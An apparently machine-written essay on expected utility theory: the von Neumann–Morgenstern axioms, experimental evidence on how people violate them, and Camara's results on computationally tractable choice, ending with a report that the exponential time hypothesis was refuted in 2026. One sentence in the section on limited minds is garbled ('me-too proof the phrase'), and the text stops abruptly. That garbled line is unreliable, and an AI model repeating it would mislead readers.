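# Expected-utility representations for boundedly rational decision-makers

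## What does it mean to have a utility function?

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A person who follows it gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, they multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the products, then choose the option with the highest total. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions, called axioms, makes exactly the choices that some set of utilities would produce, even if they never assign utilities to outcomes.

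The axioms require perfect consistency across every option a person might compare, even though they look mild. People guess, round off and give up halfway, and machines run out of time or precision. Does a decision-maker who is only nearly consistent still have a utility function in a useful sense? The answer depends partly on what "having" one means, and people use the phrase for at least two different things.

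### Why a ranking is not enough

Early in the twentieth century, many economists doubted that numerical utilities meant anything. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, describes the challenge from Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists", who held that choices are the only secure evidence about what people want. Someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk reveals a preference order. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit that order, but 100, 0 and −8 fit it equally well. This is a serious problem for expected utility, which is a probability-weighted average and so depends on the gaps between the numbers as well as their order.

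The solution is to look at choices between gambles, as Frank Ramsey saw in 1926. Von Neumann later rediscovered the idea in a simpler form, which he and Morgenstern published in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944).

### Lotteries and the axioms

A lottery, in this theory, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A certain outcome counts as a lottery too, with probability 1. The expression pA + (1 − p)B stands for the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise, and A and B may themselves be lotteries. To prefer A to B, on the rough definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, is to find A more desirable or choice-worthy. In symbols, A ≻ B means that the person prefers A, A ∼ B means that they are indifferent, and A ≿ B means that one or the other is true. The axioms are then:

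- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both (which is indifference).
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then for some p from 0 to 1, pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: for any A, B and C, and any p above 0 and up to 1, A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing two lotteries in the same proportion with the same third lottery leaves their ranking unchanged.

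Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Continuity rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. For example, someone who prefers £10 to £5, and £5 to death, violates continuity if they would choose £5 over a gamble between £10 and death however small the chance of death.

The independence axiom is what makes the formula a probability-weighted average of utilities. The usual argument for it uses a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the person gets A or B, whichever they picked beforehand. If it lands tails, they get C regardless. The pick matters only if the coin lands heads, and then it is a choice between A and B, so someone who prefers A to B should pick A here too.

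The textbook and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* both state only the forward half of the "if and only if" in Independence, from the plain lotteries to the mixtures. That half is too weak to guarantee a utility function. Suppose someone cares only about having some chance of a prize. They are indifferent between all lotteries with a non-zero chance and prefer any of them to having no chance. Their preferences satisfy the other three axioms and the forward half of Independence, but no utilities fit, because expected utility would have to rise with every increase in the chance.

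The textbook also lists a fifth axiom, Reduction, under which two lotteries are equally good if they lead to the same outcomes with the same final probabilities, however many stages they have. Other presentations build this into the notation, so that an even chance of either C or a fair coin toss between A and B is by definition the lottery with a quarter chance of A, a quarter chance of B and a half chance of C. Both approaches assume that the decision-maker multiplies the probabilities correctly. Someone who can't do this in their head may rank two descriptions of the same lottery differently.

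### The theorem

If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a function u that gives each outcome a number such that, for all lotteries A and B,

A ≿ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B).

The expected utility of an option A is EU(A) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), the average of the utilities of its outcomes x₁ to xₙ, weighted by their probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The function u is an expected-utility representation of an agent's preferences if ranking options by expected utility matches those preferences. It is unique except for its unit and zero point. Another function v represents the same preferences in this way exactly when v = a·u + b, with a greater than 0.

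Peterson's *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* treats the theorem as an if-and-only-if claim, so it has to be proved in both directions. The easy direction is showing that preferences with an expected-utility representation satisfy the axioms. For Independence, EU(pA + (1 − p)C) = p·EU(A) + (1 − p)·EU(C). When this lottery is compared with pB + (1 − p)C, the C term is the same on both sides and cancels, leaving only the comparison between EU(A) and EU(B). This direction also implies that a person whose preferences violate any axiom, even in a single case, has no exact expected-utility representation.

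### Building the function from indifference

Suppose a person prefers a week at the seaside to a weekend in town, and a weekend in town to staying at home. The unit and the zero of the utility scale are conventions, so we can set u(seaside) = 1 and u(home) = 0. To find u(weekend), we offer the person a choice between the weekend for certain and a lottery with chance p of the seaside and chance 1 − p of home. They take the lottery at p = 0.95 and the weekend at p = 0.2. Continuity implies that they are indifferent at some p, say 0.6. The lottery then has expected utility 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so u(weekend) = 0.6. An outcome's utility on this scale is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery with chance p of the best outcome and chance 1 − p of the worst.

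That one number is enough to rank any two lotteries over the three outcomes, for example these:

| Lottery | Seaside | Weekend | Home | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| M | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

L has much better odds of the seaside, while M makes it far less likely that the person stays at home, so it isn't obvious which to take. By Independence, the person can swap every chance of a weekend for the lottery they found equally good, 0.6 seaside and 0.4 home. After the swap, L is a 62% chance of the seaside and M a 65% chance, with home as the alternative in both, so the person prefers M. If the point of indifference had been 0.5, they would have preferred L, by 0.6 to 0.575, even with the three outcomes ranked in the same order. The point of indifference therefore gives information beyond the ranking, which the ordinalists thought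 choices could not supply.

With a small change, the method also covers outcomes better than the seaside week or worse than home. If the person is indifferent between the seaside week for certain and an even chance of a seaside month or home, then 0.5 × u(month) + 0.5 × 0 = 1, so u(month) = 2. If they are indifferent between home for certain and a lottery that gives the seaside week with probability 0.75 and a week in hospital otherwise, then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × u(hospital) = 0, so u(hospital) = −3.

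MacIver (2014) points out in *Order dependence in preference elicitation* that finding an exact utility function may take infinitely many either-or questions, but finitely many can approximate it as closely as desired. Halving the interval with each question works well. Questions at p = 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625 place the utility of the weekend between 0.5625 and 0.625. The preference between L and M reverses at a utility of about 0.545, which is below this interval, so four answers settle that choice. Ten would determine the utility to within a thousandth. The procedure assumes that a person answers the same question the same way each time, since otherwise there is no fixed value for it to converge to.

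### What the numbers leave open

The textbook compares utility with temperature. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, so "twice as hot" means nothing on these scales, but comparisons between *differences* in temperature give the same result on both. Utilities work the same way. If we multiply the holiday utilities by 10 and add 5, L scores 11.2 and M scores 11.5, so M still ranks higher.

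The theorem doesn't require the person to know the function, consult it, or be able to calculate expected utilities. In *Pinpointing Utility*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, nyan_sandwich quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern's remark that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". nyan_sandwich advises doing nothing with utilities except averaging them and comparing the results. A utility of 0.6 is not an amount of pleasure, and comparing one person's 0.6 with another's is meaningless because the unit and zero point of each person's scale are arbitrary.

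Utility is also different from money. Many people would take £100 for certain over a 20% chance of £1,000, although the gamble pays £200 on average. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns £0, £100 and £1,000 the utilities 0, 1 and 4. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.8, compared with 1 for the certain £100, so choosing the £100 violates no axiom. Outcomes can also be things that happen to other people, so the theory doesn't assume selfishness.

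*Pinpointing Utility* argues that utilities are useful even though they come from choices between gambles and serve only to rank gambles, because some of a person's preferences determine others. Suppose someone is indifferent between a tasty sandwich and a 1-in-500 chance of spending tomorrow as a whale, and also between the sandwich and a 30% chance of sun instead of rain. To be consistent with expected utility, they must then be indifferent between certain sun and a 1-in-150 chance of the whale day, a prediction that may be false of a real person.

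This also seems to me-too proof the phrase against a tempting shortcut.

The axioms are the only testable part of the claim that a person has a utility function. Defining a utility function as whatever determines a person's choices removes the axioms from the claim, because everyone then has a utility function no matter what they choose.

### Limited minds

Herbert Simon, who coined the term "bounded rationality", thought that economists had started from the wrong model of the decision-maker. In 1955 he proposed a standard of rational behaviour "compatible with the access to information and the computational capacities" that real organisms have. He often used the example of chess, where he reckoned that working out the best move exactly would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. The statistician Leonard Savage gave another example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia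 of Philosophy also reports. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute that digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the computing costs more than the prize.

A bounded decision-maker is a person or machine whose time, memory or precision limits how well it can choose. Many economists still model such a decision-maker as maximising utility, with the effort of thinking as one more constraint. Simon instead proposed satisficing, which means looking through the options and stopping at the first one that reaches a preset level of "good enough".

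Satisficing can violate the axioms. Suppose the holidaymaker scores options by the utilities above and accepts anything that scores at least 0.6. The seaside week and the weekend both pass, so they count as equally good. If each is mixed with a 30% chance of staying home, the seaside mixture scores 0.7 and passes, but the weekend mixture scores 0.42 and fails. The two mixtures no longer count as equally good, which violates Independence.

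### Two ways to have one

A LessWrong post of 2 April 2013 distinguishes two senses in which someone might have a utility function. In the first, their choices obey the axioms, so a suitable u exists, whether or not anything in their head corresponds to it. In the second, they hold an explicit utility function and try to maximise its expected value, but sometimes break the axioms because they take shortcuts. The post compares these lapses to floating-point arithmetic, in which computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). According to the post, humans have a utility function in neither sense.

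The first sort of decision-maker is an as-if maximiser. The name fits the method the economist Milton Friedman defended in 1953, which models people's behaviour as if they maximised, without asking what produces it. An as-if maximiser can be very simple. If the only outcomes are winning and losing, the rule "take the better chance of winning" satisfies every axiom, and a person can follow it without knowing what utility is.

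The second sort is an explicit maximiser, which can violate the axioms if it rounds even slightly. For example, a program might store the holiday utilities and, to save time, treat any two options as tied when their scores differ by less than 0.05. It would tie L (0.62) with M (0.65), and M with a plain 69% chance of the seaside (0.69), but it would prefer the 69% chance to L because their scores differ by 0.07. This violates transitivity, so no utility function exactly represents the program's choices, including the one it stores.

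LessWrong's reference page *Utility Functions* requires that outcomes with higher utility always be preferred to those with lower utility. It adds that the concept may still help in understanding systems that store no such function, because removing exploitable errors should eventually bring their behaviour close to a utility maximiser's. The theorem alone does not establish that correcting such errors has this effect.

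### Three meanings of "approximately rational"

"Approximately rational" seems a fair description of the tie-making program, but the phrase has at least three meanings, and a decision-maker can meet one and fail badly under another.

Having a utility function can mean that a person's preferences almost satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Someone who prefers A to B might still prefer a mixture of 50% B and 50% C to one of 50% A and 50% C, but reverse that ranking once A's share rises to 51%. Their preferences then satisfy the independence axiom up to a small adjustment of the proportions, usually written ε. This definition does not involve a utility function, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not establish whether one exists that nearly fits such a person.

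Having a utility function can also mean making nearly optimal choices for a utility function given in advance, so that the expected utility of the chosen option is never more than ε below that of the best available option. The tie-making program meets this condition with ε = 0.05 when it chooses between two options. Satisficing also fits this meaning, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "ε-efficiency" methods can capture the choices it allows once the level of "good enough" is fixed.

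Having a utility function can also mean that a small correction would make the choices consistent. In *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, niplav draws preferences between definite options as arrows in a diagram and looks for the consistent ranking that takes the fewest edits to reach. The related post *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* describes the aim as changing the preferences as little as possible, and notes that the right repair depends on how one measures the change. Even with a fixed measure, several repairs may tie. If someone prefers the seaside to the weekend, the weekend to home, and home to the seaside, reversing any one of the three arrows restores consistency, and each reversal gives a different ranking.

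A person's choices can fit one of these meanings without fitting another. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between each pair of twenty options whose utilities all lie within 0.001 of one another. Every choice is nearly optimal, but making the 190 choices consistent would typically require reversing dozens of them. Conversely, someone who chooses consistently hundreds of times and then once picks the worst option over the best needs only one reversal, although that choice loses as much utility as a choice can. Someone who always prefers home to the weekend and the weekend to the seaside, and ranks lotteries to match, can satisfy every axiom while doing as badly as possible by the utilities in the holiday example.

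## Which axioms do people break?

Psychologists and economists have tested the axioms on people since the 1950s, usually by offering them pairs of lotteries and checking whether any utility function could produce their choices. Independence has drawn the most attention. In 1953 Maurice Allais published two examples in which natural choices violate it, and many later experiments are variations on them.

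### The common-ratio problem

The best-known version of one of Allais's examples comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979). The psychologists gave 95 people two hypothetical choices with prizes in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family earned about 3,000 pounds a month.

| Choice | Option | Share choosing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 3,000 for certain | 80% |
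| First | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% |
| Second | 25% chance of 3,000 | 35% |
| Second | 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% |

Most people took the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. No utility function allows both preferences to be strict. We can choose the zero and unit of the utility scale, so let u(0) = 0 and u(4,000) = 1, and write x for u(3,000). Anyone who prefers a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000 must have x > 0.8. Anyone who prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000 must have 0.2 > 0.25x, which means x < 0.8. If x is exactly 0.8, the person is indifferent both times and may choose either option.

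The second choice mixes each option in the first with a 75% chance of nothing, which reduces the probabilities of winning from 100% and 80% to 25% and 20%. Under the independence axiom, this mixing should not change which option a person prefers. Economists call the switch from the safer to the riskier option the common-ratio effect because both probabilities shrink by the same ratio.

At least 45% of the 95 people must have switched this way, since groups of 80% and 65% can't overlap by less. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) report in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* that the raw data are lost, so nobody can work out the exact share. They collected data from 39 other articles, covering 143 experimental designs and 14,909 pairs of answers. The effect appeared in 59.4% of the designs, meaning that people who switched in the usual direction clearly outnumbered those who switched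 in the opposite one. In 30.1% there was no effect, and in 10.5% it was reversed.

How often people show the pattern depends heavily on the experiment's design. Shrinking the probabilities further, from a ratio of 0.25 (the median in these studies) to the 0.01 that Allais used, adds about 13 percentage points to the chance that a person shows it. A middle prize close to the top prize also makes the pattern more likely. Large real prizes seem to make it less likely, though that result loses statistical significance once the analysis allows for similarities between studies from the same country. Blavatskyy and colleagues reserve judgement on what the 59.4% means for expected utility, because published studies may over-represent designs that produce the pattern.

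The evidence for Allais's other example is less consistent. In it, people choose between two lotteries that share a large chance of the same prize, then choose again after the experimenter replaces that shared prize with nothing. Independence implies that this change should not affect their choice. In an earlier study of 81 designs, the same three economists found the expected violation in 46.9% of them and the reverse in 19.8%.

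Researchers also dispute what causes the common-ratio effect, since random error in people's answers might produce some of it. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) found no systematic common-ratio preference among 900 people.

### One lottery, two descriptions

Kahneman and Tversky also presented the second choice as a two-stage game. In the first stage, players have a 75% chance of leaving with nothing and a 25% chance of going on to the second. Those who go on receive either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, but they must choose between these before the game starts.

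Multiplying the probabilities gives a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, the same lotteries as before. Yet 78% of the 141 people who answered this version chose the 3,000, compared with 35% when Kahneman and Tversky stated the final probabilities directly. People apparently ignored the first stage, which both options share, and compared only the second.

This is a framing effect, because changing the description changes the choice. Under the coin-toss argument for Independence, people should ignore the shared stage, and those who answer the two-stage question as they answered the original first choice do so. The effect instead violates Reduction, the principle that only the final probabilities matter. Consistent with this, presenting the options in the meta-study as simple lotteries, instead of in stages, raised the chance of the common-ratio pattern by about 21 percentage points.

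An experimenter who wants to recover someone's utilities therefore has to worry about wording, since different wordings can lead to different utilities.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory to describe how people actually choose, and it has become the main descriptive rival to expected utility. In prospect theory, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, often their current position, instead of valuing their total wealth. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe the value function as "concave for gains, convex for losses, and steeper for losses than for gains", so losing £100 matters more than gaining £100. People also replace probabilities with decision weights, which exaggerate small probabilities and understate large ones.

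The weights can account for the common-ratio effect because they fall much more between certainty and an 80% chance than between a 25% and a 20% chance. With the median parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, an 80% chance has a weight of 0.61, a 25% chance 0.29 and a 20% chance 0.26, and the value of 3,000 is 0.78 times the value of 4,000. If the value of 4,000 is set to 1, the certain 3,000 in the first choice has a weighted value of 0.78, compared with 0.61 for the 80% chance of 4,000. In the second choice, the 20% chance of 4,000 has the higher weighted value, 0.26 compared with 0.23 for the 25% chance of 3,000.

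People fairly clearly violate Independence, but it is much less clear that they do so because they prefer certainty. Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility did well when all the options were risky but failed near certainty for about 40% of subjects, and that these failures did not fit prospect theory's probability weights. Jain and Nielsen (2024), in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, used lotteries from across the whole range of probabilities and found that violations opposite to the usual "certainty effect" were much more common than violations consistent with it.

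### Continuity

A preference for certainty might also break continuity. Suppose someone values certainty for its own sake, so they prefer £99 for sure to any gamble between £100 and nothing, even one with a 99.9999% chance of £100. They still prefer £100 for sure to £99 for sure. No probability of winning then makes them indifferent between the gamble and the £99, because the gamble is worse at every probability below 1 and better at 1. Andreoni and Sprenger favour a model with a direct preference for certainty, which allows this kind of jump.

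Violations of continuity would be hard to observe. A person who refuses a gamble with a 99.9% chance of the good outcome may accept it at 99.99%, and however many refusals an experimenter records, there is always a smaller risk left to offer. People cross roads for trivial benefits, which suggests that they accept some tiny risk of dying, but no finite list of choices can prove or disprove continuity by itself.

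### Preferences that run in a circle

Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce them on purpose, using five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
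| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed the chances of winning as shaded sectors of a disc, without numbers, so that people could not calculate the expected values. He expected some people to overlook the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize, but to notice the larger difference between a and e and choose the better odds. This shortcut is much like treating two options as tied when their scores are close.

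Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose first answers leaned toward intransitive preferences. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. Since people don't always repeat their answers, he counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight showed some cycle, and his statistical test rejected transitivity for five.

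One student later explained the rule much as Tversky had guessed it. Asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." The spacing of the gambles also mattered. Of 36 other students in a single session, 13 met the screening criterion with these gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability.

For decades researchers cited cycles in people's majority choices as proof that their preferences are intransitive. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober objected in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that such cycles can appear even when every choice comes from a consistent ranking. They describe an academic who always meets a student at whichever of two places is closer to her classroom that day. On Mondays she ranks the alumni centre first, then the library, then the coffee shop. On Wednesdays her order is library,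 coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Over the term she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her preferences are transitive every day but change from day to day.

But changing rankings can't explain every pattern. Suppose someone picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. Whenever they rank C above A, they must also rank either B above A or C above B, and each happens only 10% of the time, so they can pick C over A at most 20% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's data against limits of this kind and found one significant violation among the eight students. The student with the 85% cycle also exceeded the limits, but by amounts that chance could easily produce in 20 repetitions.

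They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and added two new sets of gambles. One student broke the limits significantly. They also examined 107 older data sets that pooled answers across people. Four of these showed significant violations, about as many as expected by chance. Birnbaum and colleagues (2016), in *Risky decision making*, count three attempts, including this one, that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

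Researchers still disagree about whether people violate transitivity. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews Bayesian analyses of Tversky's experiment and four replications, which find strong evidence against the changing-rankings model for about a quarter of participants. That is too many to dismiss, but it probably overstates how common intransitive cycles are in ordinary life, because all five studies used gambles that Tversky had designed to provoke them, and some selected participants who seemed prone to them.

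### Indecision and the paid coin toss

Completeness is hard to test because most experiments make people choose between two lotteries even if they can't compare them. Researchers instead look for signs of indecision, such as participants changing their answers or letting a coin decide.

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) gave 80 students in Los Angeles a series of choices between lotteries and paid them for one choice picked at random. Some choices were easy. A hard one was between a lottery with a 75% chance of 38 tokens and a 25% chance of 77, and a lottery with an even chance of 16 or 94. When the same questions came up three times, well spaced out, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one.

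Forgetting or a passing change of mood might explain that, so in another part of the experiment the students faced each question three times in a row and knew in advance that they would. Still, 71% gave different answers to at least one question. Almost all the switching was on hard questions, with 70% of students switching on those and 6% on the easy ones. Some questions also let the students pay one token, worth five cents, to have a computer toss a coin for them, and 29% did so at least once.

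Someone who is indifferent between two lotteries can change their answer without breaking any axiom, but paying for a fair coin toss to choose between them does break one. The toss has an expected utility halfway between those of the two lotteries, so it can't beat the better one even when it is free. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, most of the students who switched answers during the announced repeats said they had done it deliberately, often to hedge or diversify. An expected-utility maximiser has no reason to hedge here, since only one choice counts for payment. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that a wish to randomise drives most of the switching, though this assumes that people's tastes do not change between repeats.

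This doesn't prove that the students couldn't compare the lotteries. A person with complete preferences might violate Independence simply because they like mixtures. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney ran an experiment to separate these explanations and found that incomplete preferences accounted for only a small share of people's choices to mix. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) replicated the switching but found that difficulty didn't explain it. People switched more when eye-catching features of the lotteries, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes, conflicted.

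### Systematic and rare departures

Experimenters can most reliably produce violations of Independence and responses to wording, and they can predict when these are likely. For example, the common-ratio effect is more likely when the odds are long and the prizes are close together, and less likely when the description divides the lottery into stages. People also change their minds on hard questions often and fairly predictably, but this is weak evidence that their preferences are incomplete. Clear preference cycles are rare, occurring in a minority of people and mostly with gambles designed to produce them.

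## Can a decision-maker with limited time obey the axioms?

Most of the experiments described so far offered participants two simple lotteries at a time, and with some care participants could have obeyed the axioms. In everyday life, a shopper chooses among hundreds of products and an investor among dozens of assets, and the best choice of one product or asset may depend on all the others.

Some preferences are easy to follow however many decisions there are. For example, someone who is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies every axiom without thinking. It is harder to say which utility functions a person with limited time can follow. The economist Modibo Camara used results from computer science to answer this in *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021).

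### Many decisions at once

In Camara's model, a person makes n decisions, each with k options. An outcome is a list of numbers x₁ to xₙ, such as the amount of each product they get, and each option is a lottery over one of those numbers. The person can combine the options freely, so there are kⁿ combinations, but a description of the menu only has to list n × k lotteries. With 30 decisions and two options for each, the description lists 60 lotteries, but there are more than a billion combinations.

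Camara models the decision-maker as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. Choices are tractable if the program's running time grows at most as a polynomial in the length of the menu's description. This standard is generous, since it allows a procedure that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps, which nobody could run for long lists. It rules out checking all kⁿ combinations. Tractability is a property of choices across all menus. For any single menu, a program could store the answer in advance, so even the hardest choice would be tractable.

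In one of Camara's examples, a person can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, and doesn't mind which. Their utility is 1 if they get any fruit and 0 if they get none. For each type of fruit, they must choose whether to receive it if a fair coin lands heads or if it lands tails. If they take the apple on heads and the pear on tails, they are certain to eat, so their expected utility is 1. If they take both on heads, it is 0.5.

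Choice bracketing means making each of several decisions separately, ignoring how they combine. A person who does this sees only that each option gives a 50% chance of a fruit, so they are indifferent every time and may end up with 0.5 when they could have had 1.

### Why the fruit problem is hard

Coordinating the choices is easy with one coin but becomes much harder when the fruit depends on many different events. Camara proves this by translating a well-known logic puzzle into a menu of fruit.

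The puzzle, MAX 2-SAT, starts with a list of clauses such as "a is true or b is false", each mentioning two variables. The task is to make each variable true or false so that as many clauses as possible hold. For example, take these four:

1. a is true or b is true.
2. a is false or c is true.
3. b is false or c is false.
4. a is true or c is false.

To build the menu, we replace the coin with a wheel that has four equal sectors, one for each clause, and assign a fruit to each variable. For each fruit, the person chooses a "true" ticket or a "false" ticket. A ticket pays out when the wheel stops on a clause that would be satisfied by giving the fruit's variable the value on the ticket.

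| Fruit | "True" ticket pays on | "False" ticket pays on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple (a) | 1, 4 | 2 |
| Pear (b) | 1 | 3 |
| Plum (c) | 2 | 3, 4 |

The person gets at least one fruit exactly when the wheel stops at a clause that their choices satisfy, so their expected utility is the share of clauses satisfied. Someone who considers each fruit separately takes the tickets with the better odds, "true" for the apple and "false" for the plum. Whichever pear ticket they add, they get no fruit on sector 2, and their expected utility is 0.75. The best choice is "true" for the apple, "false" for the pear and "true" for the plum, which gets them at least one fruit on every sector.

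Three fruits give only eight combinations to check. With hundreds of fruits, a person who always found the best combination quickly would also solve large MAX 2-SAT puzzles quickly. Computer scientists proved in 1976 that no polynomial-time program can do this unless P = NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of those whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that the classes differ, but 88% of the theorists who answered a 2018 poll thought they did.

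### Caring about total income

The fruit utility function is symmetric, meaning that swapping the amounts of two fruits makes no difference. Camara's Theorem 1 covers every symmetric utility function. If P ≠ NP, and a person's choices are symmetric, tractable and consistent with expected utility, then their utility function must be additively separable:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

Someone with such a function loses nothing by bracketing, because each decision affects only its own term. Camara also proves a converse. If u is additively separable and a program can calculate it efficiently, then maximising expected utility is tractable on menus whose options combine freely.

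The proof has to work for every symmetric function that is not additively separable. Any such function has two amounts, a and b, for which u(a, a, …) + u(b, b, …) differs from u(a, b, …) + u(b, a, …), with the other amounts held fixed. Camara uses this difference to encode either MAX 2-SAT or the similar problem of satisfying as few clauses as possible, which is also hard.

The encoding is sometimes harder than in the fruit example. Suppose utility is the square of the total. If each ticket pays 1, a clause that both tickets satisfy gives a utility of 4, and a clause that only one satisfies gives 1. MAX 2-SAT, however, counts the two clauses equally. Camara therefore splits each sector into three equal parts, one for each way the clause can hold, and sets the payment in one part to √(2/3) instead of 1. Every satisfied clause then has an average utility of 14/9, and every unsatisfied clause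 2/3, so the best choice again solves the puzzle.

Most economic models assume that people care about their total income and not about which investment it came from. Utility is then a function f of x₁ + … + xₙ, which is symmetric, and it is additively separable only if f is a straight line. A person with a straight-line f is risk-neutral and values every gamble at its average payoff. Someone who prefers £100 for certain to a 20% chance of £1,000 is not risk-neutral, so by Theorem 1, they can't maximise expected utility across all menus in polynomial time if they care only about their total income. They can still choose correctly between any two lotteries, but when many decisions affect the same total, the number of combinations makes the problem hard.

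### People, machines and the worst case

A common objection is that people are not Turing machines. Camara replies in a later summary, *Tractable Choice* (2023), that the theorems require only that people can't solve certain logic puzzles efficiently. If someone could reliably make the choices that Theorem 1 rules out, other people could present them with menus built from these puzzles and read the solutions from their choices.

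The other objection is that tractability depends on the worst case. A procedure might take a minute on 99% of menus and a year on the rest. A sensible person would stop after a minute and choose something adequate, which would make their choices tractable on every menu and optimal on 99% of them. Camara accepts that this may be reasonable, but points out that it isn't rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, which requires the best choice every time. Setting aside the worst case therefore requires a looser definition of rationality.

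This is a good reply, but it limits what the theorem establishes. Theorem 1 rules out perfect consistency with most symmetric utility functions. It doesn't imply that a person must choose badly often, or must choose badly on the menus they actually face.

### When some decisions depend on others

Symmetry is a reasonable assumption for money but not for most goods. Suppose someone is deciding where to live and whether to buy snow boots, a swimsuit and gardening tools. The value of each item depends on the city but not on the other items. This person's utility function is not additively separable, but it is easy to maximize. For each city, they choose the best option for each item separately, and then they compare the resulting plans. With five cities and nine items, each with five options, they evaluate 5 × 9 × 5 = 225 cases and then compare five plans, instead of evaluating 5¹⁰, or nearly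 10 million, combinations. Camara calls this kind of procedure dynamic choice bracketing.

To describe which utility functions allow such shortcuts, Camara draws a graph with a dot for each decision. A line joins two dots if, with the other decisions held fixed, utility can't be written as a sum of two parts, one for each of the two decisions. In the example, lines join the city to each item, and there are no other lines. A graph's Hadwiger number is the size of the largest group of dots, all joined to one another, that can be made by deleting dots and merging joined ones. The city graph has a Hadwiger number of 2 however many items there are. If a utility function is symmetric but not additively separable, every dot is joined to every other, so the Hadwiger number is n, the number of decisions.

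A utility function is Hadwiger separable if its Hadwiger number grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Theorem 2 states that, if a conjecture called the nonuniform exponential time hypothesis is true, tractable choices consistent with expected utility must reveal a Hadwiger separable function. Theorem 3 is the converse and does not depend on the conjecture. If utility is Hadwiger separable and can be computed efficiently, an algorithm called dynamic choice bracketing finds the best combination. When the number of options per decision is fixed, the algorithm's running time is exponential only in a quantity that grows like log n, so it is polynomial in n.

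Both theorems use a slightly looser definition of tractability, which lets the decision-maker prepare notes in advance (computer scientists call these "advice"). The notes may depend on the length of the menu's description but not on its contents, and their length must also be polynomial.

### The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

The conjecture behind Theorem 2 concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of clauses, each mentioning three variables, can all hold at once. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that solving it takes time exponential in the number of variables. Camara's nonuniform version adds that polynomial-length advice would not help. This version was the strongest of the three conjectures in the paper, and some experts doubted even the original. Ryan Williams of MIT, a prominent sceptic, told AFP that he felt vindicated when it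 was disproved (*Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

It fell in October 2026. Fortnow and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity* covered OpenAI's proof on 28 October, and Anthropic published a refutation of its own. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms solve 3-SAT with n variables in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

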